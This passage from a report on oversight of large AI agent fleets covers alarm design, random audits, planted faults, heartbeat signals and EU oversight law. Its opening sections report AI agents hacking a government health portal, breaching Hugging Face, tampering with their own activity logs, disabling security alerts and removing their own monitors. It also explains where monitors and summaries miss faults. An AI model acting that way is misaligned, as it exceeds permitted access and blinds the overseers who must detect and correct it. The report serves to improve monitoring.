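Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI for the delay. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government would also investigate why its own systems had not detected the intrusion. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he said the company had learned that it is better to warn people, even with partial information. He also agreed that the intrusion might never have come to light without OpenAI's email.

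The agency could have started closing the flaw while OpenAI was still investigating, although some checking is reasonable because an early warning can be wrong or incomplete. Chetan Arora, the software researcher at Monash University, told The Indian Express that a monitor should also have treated it as a warning sign when the agent was denied access by one route and then tried another.

The law may not always require companies to report such cases. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the EU's duty to report serious incidents applies once a model is on the market. An internal research model that OpenAI never released carried out most of the Hugging Face breach. Australia is considering mandatory reporting, which OpenAI told the inquiry it would welcome.

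### Searching the old records

OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion by reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. The company later said it was using AI models to search about 50 petabytes of data. The search used around 7,000 dedicated processors and cost more than $500,000 a day. Mediafax reports that the review will take several months.

By the time of the Australian inquiry, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. It could search for these incidents only because it had kept the records, even though no alarm had drawn attention to them at the time. The number of organisations doesn't measure what share of incidents the search finds, because the models used in the search can still miss behaviour they don't recognise.

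The agents may also have altered some of the evidence. Arora says roughly one in five of the agents in the Hugging Face investigation had tried to tamper with records of their own activity. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its monitors read, but a successful attempt might have left nothing for OpenAI to observe.

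## Which design principles keep anomalies visible at higher levels?

Control room designers have long tried to make faults visible while a system is running, so that nobody has to search old records for them, as OpenAI did. Most of their principles are based on guidelines and industrial practice rather than experiments, and there is little evidence from AI agents.

| Principle | What it should reveal | Where the evidence comes from |
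|---|---|---|
| Report severity separately from operating state | A fault in a branch that still works | Particle detectors |
| Show the number of faults and their age | A second fault behind the first | Industrial practice |
| Show "unknown" as its own state | A component that has stopped reporting | Particle detectors, and part of one small study of AI agents |
| Report retries and remaining backups | A fault that a backup has corrected | Guidance for oil platforms |
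| Suppress alarms instead of filtering them, and list what is hidden | An alarm that a rule or a person removed | Guidance, and nuclear simulators |
| Give critical alarms a fixed place | A dangerous fault during an alarm flood | Guidance for oil platforms |
| Link each summary to its records | A mistake in the summary | Two small studies of AI agents |
| Organise displays by function | A fault nobody predicted | Nuclear simulators |
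| Add an independent reporting path | A fault that the main monitors miss | Accidents, and one partial test on AI agents |
| Group data by shared resource | A fault spread thinly across teams | Recommendations |

### What a status summary should contain

ATLAS reports the severity of a fault separately from the operating state, and the bank could do the same to show that client onboarding is running but has a warning. Engineers would then have a second set of rules to maintain.

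A summary should also change when a second fault occurs, but ordinary control software doesn't always ensure this. GE Vernova's *Alarm Handling in the Multistate Digital Input Block* explains that, in its iFIX software, an input already in alarm raises no new alarm when it moves to a different alarm state, unless an engineer has selected the "Re-alarm" option. Another GE Vernova page describes a display that shows only the first of two equally severe alarms until the operator acknowledges it. On older control panels, where several sensors may share one tile, the usual remedy is *reflash*, which makes the lit tile flash again when another alarm arrives.

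A dashboard can show the number of active faults and the ages of the oldest and newest. If one fault clears just as another begins, the number stays the same, but the age of the newest fault drops to zero.

A flag's age also helps to distinguish real faults from false flags. In the earlier example of 1,000 agents, the monitor wrongly flags a healthy agent in about 0.1 percent of batches of 20 tasks. It therefore flags the same healthy agent twice in a row in only about one in a million pairs of successive batches, but it almost always flags an agent that fails 60 percent of its tasks. A flag that lasts for a second batch is probably real, although the operator has to wait for another 20 tasks. Reflash has a drawback too, since a component that flickers between two faults will keep interrupting the operator.

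Nuclear operators can mark missing data with tape, much as ATLAS uses its UNKNOWN state. According to the study question *Q66 — Operator Burdens / Annunciator Marking*, a single diagonal strip of red tape across a shared alarm tile means at least one of its inputs doesn't work. The tile can still reflash for its other inputs.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a checklist display for AI agents that included an "unknown" mark. A green check mark meant that the agent had met a requirement, a red cross meant that the evidence contradicted this, and a yellow question mark meant that the evidence was missing. They added the question mark after participants in their previous study asked for help interpreting what the agent could not find. But they tested it together with several other changes, so the results don't show how much it contributed.

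"Unknown" is also harder to define for agents than for detector parts, which are always supposed to be there. Agents start and finish all day. Unless each one reports that it has finished, the display will either fill up with unknowns or show crashed agents as finished.

Finally, a good summary shows the state of the backups. The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate wants safety-critical functions continuously visible on dedicated displays. For fire pumps, it suggests showing whether each pump is running, stopped or on standby, and whether it is under automatic or manual control. An operator who sees "one pump running, none on standby" knows that the water will stop if that pump fails, even though the pressure is normal.

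The bank could similarly show that two of three copies of a service are working, or that 99.2 percent of tool calls succeed but only 80 percent succeed on the first try. Retries happen constantly, so the display should compare the retry rate with its usual level. Otherwise, the operator will learn to ignore retries.

### Keeping hidden alarms within reach

The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate recommends suppressing alarms instead of filtering them, because an alarm that is irrelevant as a warning may still be useful as information. Under its guideline, suppressed alarms stay visible in the detailed diagrams of the plant, where they are less conspicuous than other alarms and a symbol marks them as suppressed. Operators in the Halden experiment also preferred suppression.

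A named person should be responsible for every hidden alarm. The guideline proposes that anyone who changes or shelves an alarm should have to enter their name, the reason and how long the change should last, and that the system should notify staff when that time is up. It says only that shelving itself "could" be time limited. A time limit would help when an engineer has replaced a faulty sensor but nobody has unshelved its alarm. If the limit is too short, though, operators will have to shelve the same nuisance alarm every few hours, and they may stop thinking about it.

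Automatic suppression should depend on what the system is doing now. The bank's rule for slow tools between one and three in the morning would be safer if it checked whether an update was being installed. The directorate adds that if suppression depends on an untrustworthy signal, the software must show the alarm.

The guideline also suggests raising an alarm when an expected alarm does not occur. If the credit bureau is down, every agent that requests a record should report an error. An agent that reports a clean credit history during the outage must have obtained it elsewhere, perhaps from last year's stored records. Normal suppression would hide the 300 expected errors and leave this agent looking healthy, but an alarm for the missing error would identify it.

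EPRI, a research institute for the electric power industry, describes a cheaper alternative to suppressing alarms. After a reactor trips, software can highlight the unusual alarms without removing the others. Engineers can identify the usual alarms from past incidents and simulator runs. A bad rule would highlight the wrong alarm but hide nothing. However, the list remains as long as before.

Some research supports these principles. When the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission revised its guidelines on alarm systems, it found that the research it reviewed generally confirmed the guidelines. However, they concern control rooms, where engineers know much better which alarms to expect than they do with AI agents.

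### Key alarms

*Key alarms* are a small selection of important alarms that operators can still use when everything else is overloaded. The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate wants them permanently on view, each on its own tile in a fixed place. New alarms then can't push older ones off the first screen, as they can in a list. Operators also learn the positions and can recognise patterns without reading each label. Tiles don't show which alarm came first, so operators still need a list.

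All alarms directly related to safety, such as fire and gas alarms, must be key alarms, and so must important alarms from safety-critical systems. The guideline's example is a high liquid level in the drum that keeps liquid out of the flare. Liquid in the flare pipes led to the explosion at Milford Haven.

For AI agents, sensible tiles would cover an agent leaving its permitted network, an agent obtaining administrator rights, and a monitor that stops reporting. Their signals should come from software that the agents can't change. In October 2026, an OpenAI agent switched off alerts meant for the security team, so a tile that depended on those alerts would have stayed dark.

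The guideline gives reasons for key alarms but includes no experiment comparing control rooms with and without them. Key alarms work only if they are few and normally off. At Three Mile Island, at least 52 other tiles would already have been lit when a new one came on. Someone also has to choose the key alarms in advance, so they protect against known dangers rather than unexpected ones.

### From the summary to the record

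A summary is easier to check if each statement links to the records behind it, as the citations in Anthropic's reports on users do. Adomaitis, a researcher at the Swedish institute RISE, argues that operators of AI agents need to move easily between overview and detail. A colleague of his, he says, can have seven agents running in separate terminal windows, where nobody can properly see how one agent's decision affects another's work. He argues by analogy with strategy games, in which the player controls many units by zooming in on a few of them, but he offers no test of the idea.

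*AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) tested part of the idea. Its display shows a fleet of agents as workers in an office, and clicking on one opens its timeline, actions and files. Eight participants answered questions about what agents had done, using this display for one trajectory and a standard dashboard for another. With the office display they took 90 seconds per question and got 93 percent right, compared with 145 seconds and 80 percent with the dashboard. One participant's score of 50 percent with the dashboard accounts for part of the difference in accuracy.

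The participants looked up facts in a trajectory the researchers gave them. An operator with 1,000 agents has to decide which trajectory to open and may not know what to look for. Zhao and colleagues say that experiments with people steering several agents live are still needed.

The linked checklist that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested is closer to finding faults. Participants who correctly rejected a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average with the checklist and 271 seconds with the normal display, but participants caught no more of the wrong answers with it. Showing evidence can also reassure people who don't check it. In an earlier round of the research, one participant wrongly accepted an answer because the display showed supporting evidence for every criterion they could think of.

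Chemical Processing's *ASM Outperforms Traditional Interface* (2006) describes a trial with 21 operators in a chemical plant. Eleven used displays that showed several levels of detail at once, along with trends over time, and the other ten used traditional screens. The first group noticed a simulated problem before the first alarm 48 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for the second group. The first group also dealt with the problem in 10.6 minutes instead of 18.1, and succeeded in 96 percent of cases instead of 70 percent.

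However, the two groups worked in different units of the plant, and each used the type of display it already had there. Differences between the units could explain part of the result, although the scenarios were matched. In addition, a consultant wrote the article for Chemical Processing, a trade magazine, and Honeywell, which sells control systems, leads the group that developed the displays.

### Displays organised by function

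A tree organised by component can show which parts are working but not whether the whole system is achieving its purpose. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer, addressed this with the *abstraction hierarchy*, which describes a system at five levels. For anything at a given level, the level above shows why it is there and the level below shows how it works.

| Level | Cooling system | The bank's loan agents |
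|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Keep the reactor from overheating | Lend to clients who can repay |
| Balances and priorities | Heat produced and heat removed | Money lent and money at risk, by borrower |
| General functions | Pumping, heat exchange | Identity checks, credit assessment |
| Components | Pumps and valves | Agents and tools |
| Physical form | Location, size, wiring | Machines, software versions |

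Most dashboards for AI agents would cover little beyond the fourth row. The bank's £2 million loan to one borrower belongs in the second row, where it would be obvious.

Rasmussen and Kim Vicente based *ecological interface design* on this hierarchy. The display shows relationships that hold whenever the system works properly, so the operator can see when one stops holding, even if nobody predicted the cause. At Milford Haven, such a display would have shown the vessel's inflow beside its outflow, a comparison the operators had little time to make.

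In *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design*, Lau, Jamieson and colleagues (2008) tested the method on six licensed nuclear crews in the Halden simulator. They compared three displays for the turbine side of the plant: a computerised copy of the original wall panels, an improved version with small trend graphs, and an ecological display. All three had the same alarms.

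Each crew worked through one familiar and one unfamiliar scenario with each display, six in all. The plant's procedures covered only the familiar ones. An expert watched the turbine operators and gave them up to three points for each useful action. Lau and colleagues scored the 5 to 10 minutes before the first alarm separately from the 30 to 40 minutes after it, and adjusted the scores for how demanding the operators had found the work.

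The ecological display clearly helped in one of the four situations, noticing an unfamiliar problem before the first alarm. The displays made little difference in familiar scenarios or after the alarm had sounded. A pattern this strong would appear about 2 percent of the time by chance alone (F(2, 9) = 6.08, p = 0.02), and it accounted for 12 percent of the variation in scores.

This is the most relevant result for fault masking because it concerns faults that have not yet triggered an alarm, but it is fragile. The crucial comparison is based on six crews, with only six scores per display. The theory had predicted that the display would also help operators solve unfamiliar problems, but it did not. The expert presumably also knew which display each crew was using. A longer study, *Ecological Interface Design and Fault Management Performance*, found that operators detected and repaired faults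 faster and diagnosed them more accurately with an ecological display than with a traditional one, though individuals differed substantially.

*Ironies of Generative AI* (2024) recommends ecological interface design for generative AI, for example to show programmers how a suggestion would affect the rest of their code. Applying it to a fleet of agents would be harder. A power station obeys the conservation of mass and energy, so many faults will upset a balance even if no engineer anticipated them. The bank has a few such balances. Every application received should be approved, refused or pending, and the loans on the books should match the money paid out. But no law of nature determines the right credit decision from a client's documents, so an agent can make wrong decisions without upsetting any balance.

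### A second path to the operator

According to Mitchell and colleagues, "human-in-the-loop" helps only if "the human can independently see into the loop". A reporting path is independent if it doesn't pass through the same layers or the same model as the main one. At Three Mile Island, the light for the relief valve showed that the command to close it had been sent. A sensor on the valve would have provided a second path by measuring whether the valve had closed.

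The bank could use ordinary software to compare the records the agents used with the credit bureau's current ones for a random sample of credit decisions. It could send client complaints directly to the operator instead of having an agent summarize them first. It could also have a monitor built on a different model read some of the trajectories, although models from different companies still share many errors.

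An independent second check can be useful even if it is fairly poor. If the main monitors miss 10 percent of faults and the second check catches half of those, only 5 percent of all faults go undetected.

Zhao and colleagues tested a similar idea by asking AI agents to produce 15 files from a made-up patient chart. If any files were missing, a second model compared the agent's record and files with the task and gave the agent feedback on what to fix. One such check raised the completion rate from 44 to 78 percent for one model and from 92 to 98 percent for the largest. The check used at most 1 percent of all tokens.

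The experiment shows the value of checking the files instead of trusting the agent's report. It only partly tested independence, because the checking model belonged to the same family as the agents. The score also measured only whether the files existed, not whether their contents were correct.

Two monitoring paths will sometimes give conflicting results, and the operator then has to investigate which one is wrong. This takes time, but the conflict is a useful warning that a single path can't provide.

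### The same data, grouped differently

Some faults are spread so thinly across the tree that they look like normal variation in every branch. Suppose one agent in each of the bank's 20 teams receives a new version of a tool that raises the agent's failure rate from 1 to 6 percent. Every agent completes 20 tasks.

| Grouping | Tasks | Failures normally expected | Failures expected now |
|---|---|---|---|
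| One team | 1,000 | 10, give or take 3 | 11 |
| Whole deployment | 20,000 | 200, give or take 14 | 220 |
| Agents with the new tool version | 400 | 4, give or take 2 | 24 |

The first two rows would worry almost no one, but the third leaves little doubt that something is wrong, even though all three use the same data. The monitor only has to record the tool version and keep it when condensing the records.

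Other useful groupings for the bank would be by model, by data source and by the owner of the business that receives a loan. Reid and colleagues recommend giving overseers a map of how information flows between agents, and using a standard, readable form for every handover that states the task, the sender and the receiver. Both would help an operator find what a group of misbehaving agents has in common. Reid and colleagues based these recommendations on a review of known risks and didn't test them in the report.

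More groupings also produce more false patterns, just as more agents produce more false flags under the worst-of rule.

### The 1,000 agents again

With these principles, the bank's top-level display could look very different. Suppose that by ten in the morning, 100 agents have stopped reporting. One of the other 900 fails 60 percent of its tasks, while the rest fail 1 percent. The main model is busy, so a less accurate backup model answers 30 percent of requests. Forty agents have each lent £50,000 to businesses with the same owner.

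A display that averages the agents still reporting would show a failure rate of 1.07 percent and a green tile. A majority rule would also give "normal". The redesigned display might contain these lines:

| Line | Reading at 10:00 |
|---|---|
| Operating state | Running |
| Severity | Warning |
| Not reporting | 100 of 1,000 agents, since 09:10 |
| Flagged agents | 2, with about 1 expected by chance; the worst failed 12 of 20 tasks; oldest flag 50 minutes, newest 4 minutes |
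| Backups in use | Backup model answers 30% of requests, since 08:00 |
| Largest total lent to one owner | £2 million, in 40 loans by 40 agents |
| Hidden alarms | 3 suppressed, 1 shelved until 16:00 by the night shift |
| Key alarms | Network limits, administrator rights, monitors: all clear |

The line about flagged agents is more useful than a simple count because a healthy agent would almost never fail 12 of 20 tasks. The operator could open the underlying records from each line.

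This display has about one line for each fact an operator needs, but only because the example's faults are already known. The £2 million appears because someone decided to group loans by owner. If the credit-history tool were returning last year's records, all eight lines could look the same, and probably only the independent comparison with the credit bureau would reveal the error.

### Rationing the exceptions

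Each of these principles puts back information that a summary removed, so together they can overload the operator again, which the summaries were meant to prevent. If each of the eight lines gave a false warning on 5 percent of shifts, independently of the others, the operator would get at least one false warning on 34 percent of shifts. With fifty such lines, the operator would get at least one on 92 percent of shifts.

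One answer is to add readings without adding alarms. The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate aims for an alarm display that is empty when the plant is normal, and most lines in the redesigned display can likewise go without alarms. The operator reads the backup line at the start of a shift and receives an alarm only when no backup is left. However, readings without alarms don't help an operator who doesn't look at them.

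Designers also limit how many alarms get high priority. The directorate recommends no more than four priority levels, with each level about a fifth as frequent as the one below it. Roughly 80 percent of alarms should have low priority, 15 percent the next level and 5 percent high priority. At 150 alarms a day, the operator would get about seven or eight high-priority alarms. Engineers can meet these targets by improving the system or by giving serious alarms a lower rating, and the percentages are the same either way.

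Reid and colleagues instead propose limiting each reviewer's workload. The organisation would set a maximum number of reviews per person for each level of risk, and track how long cases wait and how quickly people decide them. When the load exceeds the limit, the system must slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. Low-risk actions that are easy to reverse can go through automatically.

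Under this rule, when exceptions surge, the bank runs fewer agents instead of showing reviewers fewer warnings. If each agent raises twice as many exceptions, the bank can run only half as many agents per reviewer. That makes the cost of oversight visible to whoever pays for it, which may be why an organisation would be tempted to raise the alert threshold first.

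## How can an organisation find out what its monitoring hides?

A fault that every monitor misses leaves the same green tile on the bank operator's display as no fault at all, so a month without alarms could mean that the agents worked well or that the monitors didn't. The operator can't tell which by studying the display more carefully, so someone needs evidence from below it. They can read a random sample of unflagged work, plant faults and follow them up through the monitoring layers, send test signals along the alarm path, and examine the alarms that didn't go off.

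### Random checks of unflagged work

How many records the bank has to read depends on how rare a fault it wants to find. If a share p of the unflagged records is faulty, a randomly chosen record is sound with probability 1 − p, and n of them are all sound with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one faulty record, this probability must be no more than 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

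| Share of unflagged records that are faulty | Records to read | Time at half an hour each |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 300 | 150 hours |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | 1,500 hours |
| One in a million | about 3 million | 1.5 million hours |

The sample doesn't have to grow with the deployment. About 3,000 records are enough for the second row whether the bank has 100,000 unflagged records or 100 million. But a clean sample is less reassuring in a large deployment. If reviewers read 300 records and find no faults, the bank can be 95 percent confident that less than about 1 percent are faulty. In 10 million records, that still allows for almost 100,000 faults.

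The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every fault they see, but participants in a study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues often accepted wrong answers. If reviewers recognise only half of the faults, the bank needs about twice as many records, and if they never recognise a certain kind of fault, no sample is large enough to reveal it. Reviewers also tend to miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare. The bank can measure how often its reviewers miss faults by adding a few records with known faults to the sample.

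Sampling also has to match the kind of fault. A reviewer who reads one of the 40 loans to the same owner will see an ordinary loan. To find that problem, the bank would have to sample borrowers and read all the loans to each. If 5 percent of business loans are faulty but business loans make up only 2 percent of all decisions, faulty business loans make up 0.1 percent of all decisions. Finding one takes 3,000 randomly chosen decisions, but only about 60 if someone already suspects business loans and samples only those.

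A sample can also give a rough estimate of how many faults the monitors miss. Suppose the monitors correctly flag 100 faults in a month, and reviewers find three more in a sample of 3,000 of the 100,000 unflagged records. That suggests the monitors missed about 100 faults and caught about half. But with only three cases, the number missed could plausibly be from about 20 to 290.

Software can do some of this work. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic cut the extra computing needed for one safety system from 23 percent to about 1 percent by running a light check on all traffic and a heavier check only on what the light one flags. Anything the light check wrongly passes never reaches the heavier check. An organisation with such a system could also run the heavier check on a random 1 percent of the traffic that passed. If running the heavier check on all traffic takes 23 percent more computing,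 this would add roughly 0.2 percent. People would still need to read some records, since the heavier check misses some problems too.

### Planting faults and following them up

Random checks are inefficient for rare faults, because reviewers spend nearly all their time on sound records. The alternative is to insert known faults at the bottom of the monitoring hierarchy and record how far each one gets. Suppose the bank plants 100 outdated credit records:

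| Stage | Planted faults still visible | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Records the agents used | 100 | |
| Monitor's flags | 80 | 80% |
| Team summaries | 76 | 95% |
| Top-level display | 38 | 50% |
| Operator's response | 30 | 79% |

If the bank recorded only the final result, it would know that 70 faults had been lost, and might replace the monitor. The table shows that the largest loss, 38 faults, occurs between the team summaries and the top-level display. To fix that loss, the bank may only need to change an aggregation rule.

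Engineers of distributed computer systems test them by deliberately causing failures, a technique called *fault injection*. Netflix, for example, built a tool called Chaos Monkey that shuts down servers at random to test whether the service keeps running. Such a test normally counts as a success if customers notice nothing. For oversight, the engineers also need to check whether the operator learned that a backup had taken over, because a system can recover perfectly and leave no trace of the failure.

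A complete shutdown is also easy to detect. As the Azure incidents showed, networks route traffic around a dead switch but generally not around one that drops some packets. Useful tests at the bank would therefore include making the credit-history tool return old records, or return correct ones slowly, as well as switching it off.

### Planted threats at airports

Airports have long planted faults in live work. In *threat image projection*, software adds a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, typically for 1 to 4 percent of bags. When the screener reports a threat, the software immediately reveals whether it was artificial. If it was, the screener checks the bag again with the added image removed.

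In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed 1.2 million artificial threats shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. They compared the screeners' scores with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who found more artificial threats also did better in the covert tests. Those who scored one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the real item.

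However, screeners found 79 percent of the real items, a lower rate than for artificial ones, so the scores were too optimistic. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who detects 90 percent of artificial threats should not be expected to detect 90 percent of real ones. The same probably applies to planted faults at the bank. Their detection rate is more useful for comparing monitors, or the same monitor over time, than for estimating how many real faults get through.

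The scores also became less useful as they improved. In the first half-year, 93 images per screener were enough to distinguish better screeners from worse ones with the minimum reliability researchers recommend. By the eighth, it took 189 because most screeners were close to the maximum score. They may have become better at finding threats or just more familiar with the images, and the data couldn't show which. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when the average detection rate approaches 90 percent.

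### Do planted faults resemble real ones?

Artificial threats can look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 X-ray images to which software had added a threat. They judged that 34 percent contained a visible flaw, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through a shoe, or an implausible scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65 percent of the images of loose items in a tray, but only 8 percent of the images of bags. Screeners could therefore learn to look for the flaws instead of the threats.

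Planted faults at the bank could have similar flaws. Invented clients might have unusually tidy documents, and a monitor built on a language model might recognise them as tests. A copy of a past application with one detail changed, such as last year's credit record in place of the current one, would be more realistic. Faults that reviewers find in random checks are also good ones to plant. But nobody can plant a kind of fault they haven't thought of, so planting can't replace random checks.

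Planted faults can also cause harm. In its guide to human oversight, Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), proposes a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs to test whether people notice. In one example, the system suggests an unsuitable insulin dose, and the doctor has to reject it and enter the right one. The guide restricts this mode to test environments because a planted error could cause a real error in live use.

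That rule is sensible for insulin, but people may be more careful in a test environment than at work. Airports can test screeners during normal work because the artificial threat exists only on the screen. The bank could do something similar by giving invented clients accounts that cannot receive money and listing every planted fault so that staff can remove them all afterwards.

### The false alarms that tests cause

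Every planted fault that the monitors catch produces an alarm about a problem that isn't real. If an operator reviews 50 cases a week and the bank adds five planted ones, the bank needs 20 weeks to test 100 planted cases. If each takes an hour to investigate, the operator also loses five hours a week. The planted cases do have a benefit, since people search more carefully when they expect to find something.

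Frequent tests can also make real alarms seem less urgent, because the operator may assume that each one is another test. Buser and colleagues describe a related danger at airports, where screeners who only see artificial threats may assume that a bag is safe once the software indicates that it has not added one. Partly for this reason, the researchers recommend continuing covert tests, which also cover other parts of security, such as searching bags by hand.

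A detection rate also means little without the false-alarm rate. Buser and colleagues couldn't measure false alarms because many of the bags the screeners rejected broke other rules, such as those on liquids. The bank can avoid this problem by planting records it knows to be sound and counting how many the monitor flags.

### Heartbeats

An ordinary heartbeat signal shows only that a component is running. To test the monitoring path, an organisation has to send the signal along the same route as a real alarm and make sure someone is alerted if it doesn't arrive.

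At the bank, this could work as follows:

1. Every ten minutes, a test agent tries a forbidden action that can do no harm, such as opening an empty file marked as off limits.
2. The monitor flags the attempt, and the flag passes up through every level like any other.
3. A timer outside the monitoring hierarchy waits for the flag at the top and removes it before the operator sees it.
4. If the flag doesn't arrive on time, the timer alerts the operator directly.

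The operator hears about the test only when it fails. A failure would reveal a crashed monitor, a broken connection or a new rule that suppresses too much. Without the test, the operator could mistake any of these for a day without problems.

Some signals will go missing for harmless reasons. If 1 percent of 144 daily signals go missing, the timer will raise one or two false alarms a day. If it waits for two missing signals in a row, and the losses are independent, it will raise a false alarm about once every 70 days, but it will report a real break ten minutes later.

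A heartbeat tests only the path it takes, which is why the Azure machine without network access still looked healthy. If each of the bank's agents has its own monitor, a signal from one test agent can't show that a different agent has removed its own monitor, as an OpenAI agent did in October 2026. Each monitor would need its own signal, and agents must not be able to change the timer. The engineers also mustn't give test signals special treatment, or those signals may get through when real alarms don't.

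### Auditing the silent alarms

HSE says every alarm should be useful and relevant. Operators can judge this for the alarms they receive, but an audit should also cover the alarms that don't reach them.

For each suppressed or shelved alarm, the auditor can check who hid it, why, and whether the reason still holds. The auditor can also compare when alarms were hidden with when known faults occurred. If the bank's rule for slow tools suppressed 200 alarms last month and engineers were installing updates during only 150 of them, the other 50 need an explanation. These checks are possible only if the system has kept the hidden alarms instead of discarding them.

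An alarm may have stayed silent for two years because the fault it detects never occurred. It may also have a threshold that can't be reached, or refer to a tool that engineers have since renamed. The alarm history looks the same in each case, so the auditor has to plant a fault and check whether the alarm goes off.

Incidents that outsiders report first, such as the Hugging Face breach and the faults in Claude Code, are especially useful because the monitors didn't select them. For each one, the auditor can look for the lowest level that recorded it and find out why the record went no higher.

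Outside reports can also help estimate how much the monitors miss. If clients report 40 wrong credit decisions and the monitors had already flagged 30 of them, the monitors catch about 75 percent of the errors that clients notice. The estimate may not apply to other errors. A client has a reason to complain if the bank wrongly refuses a loan, but probably won't complain if the bank wrongly grants one.

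### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act classifies some AI systems as high-risk, including those for credit scoring. Its current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires that people can oversee such a system effectively while it is in use. The provider must enable them to monitor it with a view to "detecting and addressing anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". The overseers must also be able to override its output, stop it, and remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much.

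These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for uses such as credit scoring, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July postponed them (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III (AKOS, *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*), including credit scoring. The later date applies to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

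Article 14 requires a provider to enable overseers to detect anomalies, but it does not require anyone to measure how many they detect, and it sets no minimum. It is easier to document that a provider has enabled detection than to document whether overseers detect anomalies in practice.

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe two ways to check compliance. An auditor could use a checklist to confirm that the overseer has had training and that the system has a stop button. In an empirical test, overseers would monitor the system for a set time while researchers recorded whether they noticed wrong outputs and stepped in. A checklist is cheap, but an auditor who relies on it may certify oversight that doesn't work. A test provides evidence of whether oversight works, but it takes expertise, its results may not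 apply elsewhere, and it is unclear how often to repeat it after updates or staff changes. The paper suggests combining the two, for example by testing when the checklist leaves doubts. It also warns that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant.

A European standard on human oversight is in preparation. DIN, the German standards body, published its edition of the draft, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), on 7 August 2026, with public comment open until 7 October. The table of contents covers retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention, overload and testing for automation bias. No heading mentions measuring how many faults overseers detect, although a test for automation bias could involve this. The standard is still a draft, so it doesn't yet require any such measurement.

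Other guidance is also unfinished. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) includes a separate draft on logging, which matters because audits depend on logs. Comments on the draft of ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) closed in February 2026. Both drafts concern AI systems in general.

Gardhouse and colleagues point out that many agents are not high-risk systems under the Act, and argue that its approach to oversight seems ill-suited to systems meant to work largely without people. Srikumar and Nguyen add that regulators assume agents can be monitored, which isn't yet possible at scale. They call for a shared format for agents' records that would list the models and tools an agent used and the data it accessed. This format would let an auditor trace a planted fault from one company's agent to another's.
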